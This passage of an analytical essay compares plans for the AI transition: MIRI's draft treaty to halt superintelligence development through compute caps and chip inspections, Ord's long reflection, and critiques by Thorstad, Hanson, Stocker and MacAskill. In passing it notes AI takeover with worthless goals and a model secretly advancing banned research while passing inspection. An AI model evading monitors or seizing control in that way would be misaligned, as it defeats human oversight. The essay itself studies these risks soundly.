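In a national project, the US government would race to build advanced AI and then use it to control AI development worldwide. Of the four, this is the closest to what MIRI envisioned in 2017. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for it, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, aligning the system and preventing a power grab at home. If the project had an 80% chance of meeting each challenge, independently of the rest, it would have a 21% chance of meeting all seven.

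The institute's researchers don't expect light regulation to last, because governments will get more involved as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. Until then, companies would keep racing and some would release very capable models to everyone. Better defences might not help enough, since biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against.

In the sabotage scenario, countries slow each other down by threatening to attack any project that gets too far ahead. For this to work, projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but open enough for rival governments to monitor them and interfere.

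The ratings are the authors' own, and they favour the halt because they describe how risky the world would be if one were in force. The chance that governments never agree to a halt, or that it collapses, appears only as a separate drawback. If efforts to bring about a halt had a one in four chance of success, they would usually lead to one of the scenarios in the other rows. The case for the off switch is stronger, because a government could want the ability to stop AI development without having decided to use it.

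### The draft agreement

In 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for stopping in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. In November, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team relies on a weaker claim than the book's, that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

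The United States and China would lead the coalition because most of the leading developers are based there. The team estimated that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. Other states could join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions could pressure those that refused. The two powers would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

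The draft limits training by FLOP, as ControlAI's licences do.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are very strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the size at which ControlAI would first require a licence. Two models that anyone could download in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one on that scale. The team chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms and data will make future models more capable at any given size.

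To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply chain records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access so they could tell whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later reduce the need for visits.

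Tracking only new chips would be easier, but it wouldn't be enough. Although new chips will soon outnumber old ones, the danger depends on the number of chips that remain hidden, not their share of the total. Voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough either, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Under the 16-chip limit, an unmonitored group of 16 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second, would reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. Better algorithms would weaken this protection, as they would with ControlAI's limits. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, and at that rate inspectors would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers.

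The draft would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while leaving room for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The team worries about sudden advances as well as steady progress. The transformer, for example, which is the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

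Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned algorithm research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence of banned work. Enforcing the research ban is still the weakest part of the scheme, because a few researchers can develop an idea on a whiteboard, which is easier to hide than a data centre. Each idea that spreads makes the limits on chips less effective.

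If a state or group tries to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Governments might still destroy someone's hardware, but they would be enforcing rules they had announced in advance.

### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might also leak sensitive information. Some people would die waiting for treatments that more advanced AI could have found. Nick Bostrom tries to account for these deaths in his model.

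MIRI's team also admits that a government could abuse its power to track researchers and centralise AI infrastructure. They think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This comparison depends on the company succeeding at alignment, which the team considers unlikely. If the company fails, the alternative to the halt is extinction, so the argument about authoritarianism matters most to readers who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI is.

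Such readers might prefer to continue development for now and stop later, when AI systems can help with alignment research. The team answers that early AGIs may be too weak to solve alignment, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to trust the AGIs or find a way to get useful work from untrusted ones. These doubts apply equally to the scenario MIRI described in 2017, in which an early AGI did the decisive work.

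Stopping later would also be harder to enforce. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive monitoring. This problem may already have begun. If METR is right about Anthropic, existing models can speed up the research that the treaty would ban. An inspector might confirm that a chip was running only a permitted model without learning that the model was designing a better algorithm.

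When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in conference proceedings in July, they still acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows.

### When could the halt end?

The draft sets no end date for the halt. MIRI's team wants it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. It would also be easier to end a long halt early than to extend a short one. By comparison, ControlAI asks for 20 years, and the AI Futures Project discusses a long shutdown called Plan S.

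They suggest possible conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years, and would need to agree that their methods will work on superintelligence. There would also need to be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

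These tests are better than a fixed date, but the evidence for the most important one would be hard to get. The team expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. As with ControlAI's science of intelligence, work on the weaker systems allowed during the halt might not reveal those problems. The monitored project could reduce this problem by raising capabilities in small steps, but someone would have to decide that each step was safe before the final evidence was available.

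At first, that decision would fall to the United States and China, the two governments with the most to gain from ending the halt together. The team also warns that leaders who suspect a secret project is close to superintelligence may decide it is safer to abandon the agreement and build their own.

### Enhancing human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to use the halt to make people smarter. They doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment but hope that people with enhanced intelligence could. Enhanced humans would at least start with human values, which developers don't yet know how to give an AI.

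Yudkowsky has a similar doubt about the later task of choosing humanity's future. In a 2023 note on Arbital's page on extrapolated volition, he endorsed Thomas Cederborg's criticism of a method for negotiating between different moral views. The method starts from what would happen if one participant, chosen at random, became dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1% chance of hell then cancels out the value of heaven, so the others would give up almost everything to avoid it, and the 1% could take the entire future. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to carry out the plan. He added that people at today's level of intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it, however long they deliberate.

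In this version of the order, enhancement could therefore help to end the halt safely and prepare people to decide what comes afterwards. It would probably be slow. If it worked through embryo selection, the first enhanced children would need about 20 years to grow up and train as researchers, which is the full length of ControlAI's ban. Methods that worked on adults would be faster, if anyone could find them.

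The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the halt don't mention enhancement, so governments could sign the agreement without accepting this part of MIRI's thinking. If governments did pursue enhancement, they would have to decide who gets enhanced first. A country that began with its own scientists might gain a lasting advantage, and its rivals would have a new reason to leave the agreement.

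## Toby Ord's three phases: survive, reflect, then flourish

MIRI argued in 2017 that humanity needs a stable period before it chooses its long-run future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposes a similar strategy for the whole species, in three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, then holds a "long reflection" on what is valuable, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. The strategy covers all existential risks, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. It is more abstract than ControlAI's or MIRI's proposals because Ord asks what humanity would do if everyone could act together in its long-term interest.

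In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book, Ord explained why he thinks the present is so dangerous. People have survived natural dangers for about 2,000 centuries, so the risk from them must be below about one in 1,000 per century. Nuclear weapons then gave humanity the power to threaten its own survival. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the chance of one from natural causes at only about one in 10,000.

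Ord attributes the danger to a gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. A typical species lasts about a million years, so humanity, at 200,000 years old, is like an adolescent a fifth of the way through life. A society that looks only two elections ahead is like a teenager who thinks only about the next eight hours.

ControlAI and MIRI would respond by slowing the growth of power, at least in AI. Ord advised against this in 2020. He said that if one country held back, others might move ahead and create similar risk, and that the few people working on the long-term future would probably just annoy those they wanted to persuade. He preferred to increase wisdom, for example through institutions that help countries act in their common interest. His point about annoying people is weaker now that tens of thousands have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. His point about other countries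 still applies, and is why ControlAI and MIRI want treaties.

### Preserving potential and protecting it

Ord defines existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Reaching it requires both preserving and protecting humanity's potential. Preserving it means getting through the dangers of the next few decades by working directly on the worst risks and making some early changes to norms and institutions. Protecting it means building safeguards that keep later risks low. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire and protecting to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat.

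The two parts roughly match the safety and stability phases of ControlAI's plan, A Narrow Path. But Ord wants people to work on both parts at the same time, so his first phase avoids the weakness in ControlAI's plan, where a 20-year ban has to wait for the institutions that would enforce it.

Protection is necessary because even a small risk adds up. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has already survived. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be slightly above 90%, because the risks over all future centuries would add up to only 10%. A contributor to *AMA*, a 2020 online thread of questions for Ord, wrote that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

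Ord therefore thinks of risk as a budget that all generations must share. He has two reasons to think they could stay within it. An institution that investigates and manages existential risks can reduce the danger in many later centuries, so the risk could keep falling without ever greater effort. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, after which new threats would stop appearing.

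The institutions would need up-to-date information about coming risks, the ability to act decisively and the will to do so. Like Miotti, Ord thinks they can't rely on trial and error. He suggests the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. He doesn't want a single world state, which might become totalitarian or permanently lock in bad values.

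### The long reflection

The first phase leaves open what a good future would contain. Ord argues that people can know extinction or permanent tyranny would prevent a good future without settling this question. But they need to be fairly confident about the broad shape of their goal before taking any bold action that could lock in much of the future. His examples of such actions include genetically improving human biology and letting people take on a great diversity of new biological forms. He describes the first two phases together as designing a constitution for humanity.

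The philosopher William MacAskill had been arguing for such a period since at least 2018. The researcher Michael Aird collected his early statements in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). MacAskill starts from past moral errors. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, but he defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. We probably hold beliefs that our descendants will find just as appalling. If so, spreading across the galaxy now could spread those mistakes too.

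MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, with much better technology and knowledge than we have. They would put off anything irreversible, including settling the stars, and avoid committing themselves to one moral theory. In the meantime, they could make improvements that almost any moral theory would approve of, such as greater empathy, better cooperation and a better understanding of the world. He also hopes that poverty and other particularly bad problems would be over by then.

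If people never agree, MacAskill suggests a compromise in which part of civilisation pursues art and ordinary human flourishing while other parts pursue pure bliss. Another option is to divide the universe equally among everyone alive and let them trade.

Supporters give very different figures for the length of the reflection, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years that MacAskill has also mentioned. As with MIRI's halt, the length matters less than the exit condition, which here is a judgment about confidence. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Arden Koehler asked Ord whether the reflection would just look like politics. He agreed that present political debate was far too poor for this. The participants would have to seek the truth and reach a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, not just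 a truce that reflected who was powerful at the time. When the time came to act, nobody could confirm that a consensus had met this demanding standard.

### Why a very long delay might be worthwhile

The moral argument for this order comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it begins with a calculation that seems to favour haste. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom (2003) calculated in *Astronomical Waste* that if each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, might conclude that almost nothing matters more than speeding up technology.

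Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Such a delay would therefore lose a tiny part of the future, far less than an existential catastrophe, which would lose all or most of it.

If the resources last a billion years and produce the same value every year, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds 1% of the total in expectation, so it would justify a delay of about ten million years. The acceptable delay is in fact slightly longer, because a delay loses value only if humanity survives. With a five in six chance of survival, it would be nearly 12 million years. If the resources last longer than a billion years, the acceptable delay is longer too.

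Bostrom wrote that, for a utilitarian, the instruction to maximise well-being simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" In 2013 he proposed a rule of thumb for altruists in general, which was to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't distinguish between a barely acceptable future and a superb one. This is a serious flaw if, as some philosophers argue, improving the future matters more than ensuring survival.

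The same arithmetic supports a long reflection. Ten thousand years is 0.001% of a billion years, so a reflection of that length would be worth the delay if it made the future just 0.001% better. MacAskill compares it to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

A long reflection works only if humanity is safe while it reflects. At an existential risk of one in six per century, humanity would have about a one in 80 million chance of surviving 100 centuries of reflection. At 1% per century, the chance would be about 37%. On these numbers, reflection has to come after existential security, since almost no improvement in values could make up for the extra risk.

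Bostrom thinks the argument holds for utilitarianism and for any other view that lets a significant part of what is good add up across people, as long as the view discounts the future only a little or not at all.

Person-affecting views don't count the loss of people who will never exist. Bostrom considered two cases under these views. In the first, none of the six billion people then living would survive to enjoy the resources of space, and sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them on average. This would be a terrible disaster, but of roughly the same order as the harm from poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important without overriding everything else.

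In the second case, new technology might greatly extend the lives of some people alive now. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to give this a probability below about 1%. Since the benefit to them could be enormous, even a small chance might dominate the calculation. They would lose this benefit if an existential catastrophe occurred or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. Someone with a person-affecting view would therefore have to weigh safety against speed, while a utilitarian who counts everyone should always choose safety. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in 2026 with a model of when to launch superintelligence.

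### Does risk fall and stay low?

Bostrom assumes in his calculation that humanity will have a very long future if it survives the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad tests this assumption in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model he credits to Ord.

In the model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of human extinction. Humanity has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving the first century, a (1 − *r*)^2 chance of surviving the first two, and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of each century's value multiplied by the chance that humanity survives through it, which comes to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, that is 4*v*, the value of four centuries. At 0.1%, it is 999*v*.

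If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged, the gain is *f* times *v*, whatever the level of risk. In the 20% case, removing this century's risk entirely guarantees one century, worth *v*, after which people face the same prospects as before, worth 4*v*. The total rises from 4*v* to 5*v*, a gain of one century's value.

In this model, a higher risk doesn't make reducing the risk more important. There is more danger to remove, but humanity also probably won't live long after being saved, and the two effects cancel out. Lowering a 20% risk by one percentage point gains a twentieth of *v*, equivalent to about five years of life at the present level. Bostrom had valued a reduction of one percentage point at more than ten million years.

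Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger figure. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting this century's 20% risk by 10% still gains only half of *v*. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century gains five-ninths of *v*. Even a 90% cut in every century gains only 45*v*, because the remaining 2% risk per century eventually leads to catastrophe.

The most promising repair is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which is close to Ord's view. It holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

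| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

The gain becomes very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to put a lot of effort into surviving. The second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time that remains.

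Ord doubts that the usual reasons for expecting the danger to end are strong enough. He expects humanity to grow wiser and more united, but some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Uniting all countries would therefore multiply the number of people whose safety each decision-maker considers by at most 20. Moving from a 20% risk to one in the table's bottom row requires a 2,000-fold reduction. Economic growth might lead rich societies to spend more on safety, as they do on the environment, but growth also produces new technology, which is the source of much of the danger, and each country would prefer others to pay for protection. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, which make up very little of the total risk, but would help less against a hostile superintelligence that could follow the settlers.

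Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every risk. That is a large omission for anyone planning for advanced AI, since a powerful, aligned system might fill the gap he finds in Ord's argument. But Ord has reason to fear this solution, because a single point of control could also lock in bad values.

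The model undermines the claim that getting through this century has astronomical value in itself. That value depends on what happens afterwards, so the case for Ord's first phase depends mostly on protecting humanity's potential, the part he describes in least detail. The model doesn't show that safety should come later. Cutting risk can still be worth a great deal to people alive now, and Thorstad accepts that more spending on it may be justified.

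Aird gives an example of how low the later risk might have to be. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years. The risk therefore doesn't have to keep falling, which it does in Ord's example, if it gets low enough. This is consistent with Thorstad's formula, which also gives the future an enormous value when *r* is that small.

It would be hard to know when humanity had reached existential security. With a risk of 0.1% per year, 100 billion times higher than in Aird's example, there would still be a 37% chance of a thousand years without a catastrophe, so a long quiet period would be weak evidence of security. Ord can put an upper limit on natural risks because humanity has a record of 2,000 centuries, but there is no such record for risks from new technology. Governments would have to judge from the quality of their safeguards whether the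 first phase was over, and they might disagree as sharply as they would about the stability of ControlAI's treaty.

### Would the reflection need a world government?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the second phase would be dangerous even if humanity reached it. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) argues that many people's small, related choices, and not just a few dramatic decisions, can transform a society within a few decades in ways that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require controlling what people do far more closely than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic would. Hanson says coordination on this scale would deserve the name "world government", though Ord may want only minimal international rules.

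He also thinks the reflection might never end, which would close off nearly all the options it was meant to keep open for humanity. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision forever.

Supporters can reply that Ord is concerned with bold actions that could lock in much of the future, and doesn't ask for a ban on all lasting change. A society could still allow changes that are difficult but possible to reverse. Supporters can add that for most of history people lived with very little technological change, and that the alternative may be extinction or a future that hardly anyone wants.

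The first reply helps, but how much depends on which actions are forbidden. Only a few governments and companies could launch a mission to settle another star, so inspectors could watch for one much as they would watch large data centres. Genetic changes would be harder to police because many ordinary clinics might offer them. A rule against making people ageless would be harder still, because governments might end up funding research on Alzheimer's disease while banning any drug that also let patients live past 120. Hanson's objection is therefore strong if the reflection restricts changes to human biology, one of Ord's own examples, and weaker if it restricts only space settlement and a few other projects.

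Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, finds a problem with putting survival before reflection. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Creating either would be a momentous political decision of the kind the reflection is supposed to examine. MacAskill also allows that the participants might have enhanced their intelligence, although whether to change human nature is among the main questions they would have to answer. The participants might regret what people had done to give them time to think.

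Stocker also sees little reason for the participants to remain patient. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, most of whom would sacrifice for descendants they would never meet. Whoever left first to explore the galaxy might gain a huge advantage, and as others came to expect someone to leave, they would have less reason to wait. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop people from leaving.

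Ord's best answer to the problem of order is to prefer as few binding rules as possible. Some early decisions are unavoidable, but people can make them easier to undo, for example by giving an international body narrow powers that expire unless its members renew them. However, the easier it is to end an institution's powers, the less reliably it keeps risk low, and by Thorstad's figures, much depends on keeping risk very low.

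People who fear that the reflection would never end need a rule, agreed beforehand, for when to stop. Some supporters would continue until new arguments stopped changing participants' minds, then fall back on a compromise such as dividing the available resources. This would weaken the veto that worries Hanson, but it wouldn't satisfy Stocker, who doubts that there is a single best way to live. He points out that Christian and classical ideals have remained irreconcilable through two thousand years of shared history. On his view, participants could hope for no more than MacAskill's compromise, and they might reach it in much less than 10,000 years.

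### Could an aligned AGI reflect faster?

A participant in *AMA* asked how a long reflection could fit with an AGI that shares human goals. Such a system could speed up people's thinking so much that the reflection would not be long. The participant reasoned that people would need to do most of their reflecting before they built an AGI that would act on human values.

One answer is that Ord and MacAskill can be read as saying that reflection would be worth thousands of years if humanity needed that long, which is compatible with finishing in ten. Stocker gives some idea of how fast it might go. All human thinking so far comes to something like 10^36 operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 every second. If more computation can settle moral questions, the answers might take days. He doubts that it can, because philosophers draw on the circumstances of their own lives and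 societies. People would also have to build the machine first, and they could make irreversible mistakes before it was finished.

In MichaelA's collection, MacAskill suggests that AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new experiences that could inform people's judgment. Humans would still decide what is right, or hand over those decisions gradually and over a very long time. He thinks it would be "reckless" to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, even though he is sympathetic to the idea that moral questions have correct answers.

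This differs from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI works out what people would want and acts on it. MacAskill's arrangement is slower because billions of people have to follow the arguments at human speed, but that gives them a chance to notice when an argument has gone wrong. They would still need some way to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones, and a system much more intelligent than they are could be very good at producing arguments that are persuasive but unsound.

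None of this fully answers the participant's point about timing. If AGI arrives while humanity is still trying to reach existential security, its developers will have to choose whom it obeys and what it refuses to do before any reflection has happened. Another participant raised the same worry about politics, asking whether the policing needed for security might rule out free thought.

The philosopher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, argues that it may be unwise to leave such questions to later generations, particularly for people who care most about preventing suffering. Descendants who reflect carefully and act on their conclusions will avoid most terrible futures without much help from us, so Gloor worries more about futures in which events pass a point of no return and careful, compassionate people never gain control. He grants that keeping options open has some value, but thinks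 people today may be better placed than anyone later to reduce the most pressing of these dangers.

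## The case against leaving flourishing until last

William MacAskill helped to popularise the long reflection, but he later questioned how much of humanity's effort should go into making itself safe first. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly the same priority as survival itself, and possibly more. MacAskill wrote this series of essays at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, and his colleague Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of them. If they are right, a plan that leaves flourishing until last postpones the larger problem, perhaps until nobody can solve it.

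### Survival multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill defines survival as the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Extinction would be such a loss, and so would a takeover by AI with worthless goals, even if some people lived through it. He defines flourishing as the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is then survival multiplied by flourishing.

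Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing, the value of the future if we survive, is 10% of the best possible. MacAskill describes these figures as close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving survival at 80% but making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk.

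If the chance of survival is *S* and flourishing is *F*, the ratio of the flourishing gain to the survival gain is *S*/(1 − *S*) multiplied by (1 − *F*)/*F*. In the example this is 4 × 9, or 36. The survival problem is larger only if *S* is lower than *F*, so MacAskill acknowledges that the argument fails for anyone who is pessimistic enough about survival. With a 5% chance of survival and flourishing at 10%, the survival problem would be about twice as large as the flourishing problem. MIRI's researchers could therefore accept the model and still put survival first.

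The factor of 36 compares the sizes of the two problems, not how easily people can reduce either. A city may lose far more people to old age than to fires and still save more lives by hiring firefighters than by trying to reduce deaths from old age.

It also depends on the estimate of survival. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, cites three estimates of the risk this century, including one from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The last column below applies his model to each, with flourishing at 10%.

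| Estimate | What it measures | Risk | Flourishing problem compared with survival problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of superforecasters | Human extinction | 1% | 891 times as large |
| Metaculus | Human extinction | 4% | 216 times as large |
| Ord | All existential catastrophes | 16% | 47 times as large |

None of these figures exactly matches the model's definition of survival. The first two omit AI takeovers that leave people alive, which MacAskill counts as failures to survive, so they make the ratio too high. Ord's figure covers every permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which could include some bad futures that MacAskill would count under flourishing. Superforecasters have badly underestimated recent AI progress, which is a reason to give their 1% less weight. But the chance of survival would have to fall to 10% before the two problems were the same size.

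MacAskill also expects society to neglect flourishing more than survival, because most people strongly want to stay alive and few worry about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now. He estimates that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. He writes that existential risk can be high only if there is some major failure of rationality. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that such failures are normal. He gave the example of ageing, which has killed nearly everyone who did not die of something else, yet people spend more on their local sports team than on research to prevent it. Shah's reply weakens the claim that survival will attract enough attention by itself, but it gives no reason to think that flourishing will attract more.

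### Why survivors might miss a near-best future

The figure of 10% seems very low for a civilisation that has avoided catastrophe. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defends a low figure by comparing likely futures with a demanding standard. It defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a near-best future as one with at least 90% of that value.

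They define these values through gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as a near-best one if a coin toss between the near-best future and extinction would be better than the lesser future for certain. If a typical surviving future is worth 10%, then an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of the typical one. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. Readers who find that gamble appalling even as a comparison of outcomes should put flourishing well above 10%, which shrinks the ratio of 36. At 50%, for example, the ratio falls to four.

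To show how much could go wrong unnoticed, they describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people who are happy, free and at peace, on an Earth with its nature restored. This society might still own digital minds as people own software today, and treat them badly. If it gave those minds full political rights instead, they could soon outnumber humans and control everything, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. The society might also be wrong about what makes a life go well, or let the first people to claim galaxies keep them. Its citizens could be content with any of this, much as past societies accepted slavery and many people today accept factory farming.

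If the value of the future is the product of several factors, a single flaw can remove most of it. With five factors, such as freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1, a society that scores 0.95 on four and 0.05 on the fifth has an average of 0.77 but a product of only 0.04. If the scores are random and independent, the expected product is about 0.03. A future that beats three quarters of the others still has a product of only 0.034, compared with 0.48 for one that beats 99.9% of them.

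The toy model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society that debates well and corrects its mistakes would probably do better on all five. In the extreme case where all five always have the same score, the expected product would be one sixth, more than five times as high as under independence. The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because its lowest possible value is zero.

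If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. But if there is a low ceiling on how much value humanity can add, a modest civilisation could come close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most views with a ceiling are still demanding, because if good and bad things count separately, spending even a tiny share of resources on bad ones would spoil the result. A reader who rejects both the proportional view and this argument about ceilings has little reason to accept the 10%.

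People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether later generations would aim at the best future, and argues that most people probably would not. People today agree on the value of health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who value bliss and people who value getting what they want would design very different lives. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes, but users may not want an adviser that questions their basic values, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Greater wealth might not make people much more generous, since billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

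They are more hopeful about trade. People who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a minority with larger ambitions, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Threats could ruin such bargains, for example if one group threatened to create suffering unless another gave up its resources. Trade would also fail if power were so concentrated that nobody involved in the bargaining held the right values. After considering these arguments, MacAskill put flourishing at 5–10%. He had earlier put it below 1%, so his estimate is not stable.

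### Why the chance may expire

The product would be the same if humanity secured survival now and improved its values a thousand years later, so the size of the flourishing problem doesn't by itself justify working on it early. MacAskill also needs to show that the opportunity to work on it will expire.

Sceptics reply that the opportunity never existed, because the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade unless it prevents extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers that effects faded in the past for reasons that AGI could remove. Rulers died, they couldn't determine their successors' values, and new inventions and foreign rivals upset their plans.

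He describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent. It would first train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It would then put this AGI in charge of the police and army, or build their AIs and robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, officials could reload the original AGI to check them, as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty forever.

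The first of these steps requires reliable alignment, so success in a safety stage would help make this kind of lock-in possible. This is awkward for any plan that turns to values only after that stage.

Concentrated power is another danger. A dictator could live indefinitely as a digital copy, staff the government with further copies and design a population that approved of the regime. Even a leader without these technologies might stay in power long enough to obtain them. MacAskill imagines rulers who secure ten years in power, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40. If the chance of losing power were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. With a constant 10% risk per period, it would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods. The same arithmetic explains how humanity could survive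 indefinitely in Ord's account if risk keeps falling.

The allocation of space could also become permanent. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small, fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, the first owners could keep it indefinitely. Allocating star systems first come, first served would then favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest.

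These mechanisms would work as described only if many conditions held, including a lasting advantage for defenders and AI systems that keep their goals for an extremely long time. MacAskill isn't certain that any of them will operate. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgment that can't be tested against any historical record.

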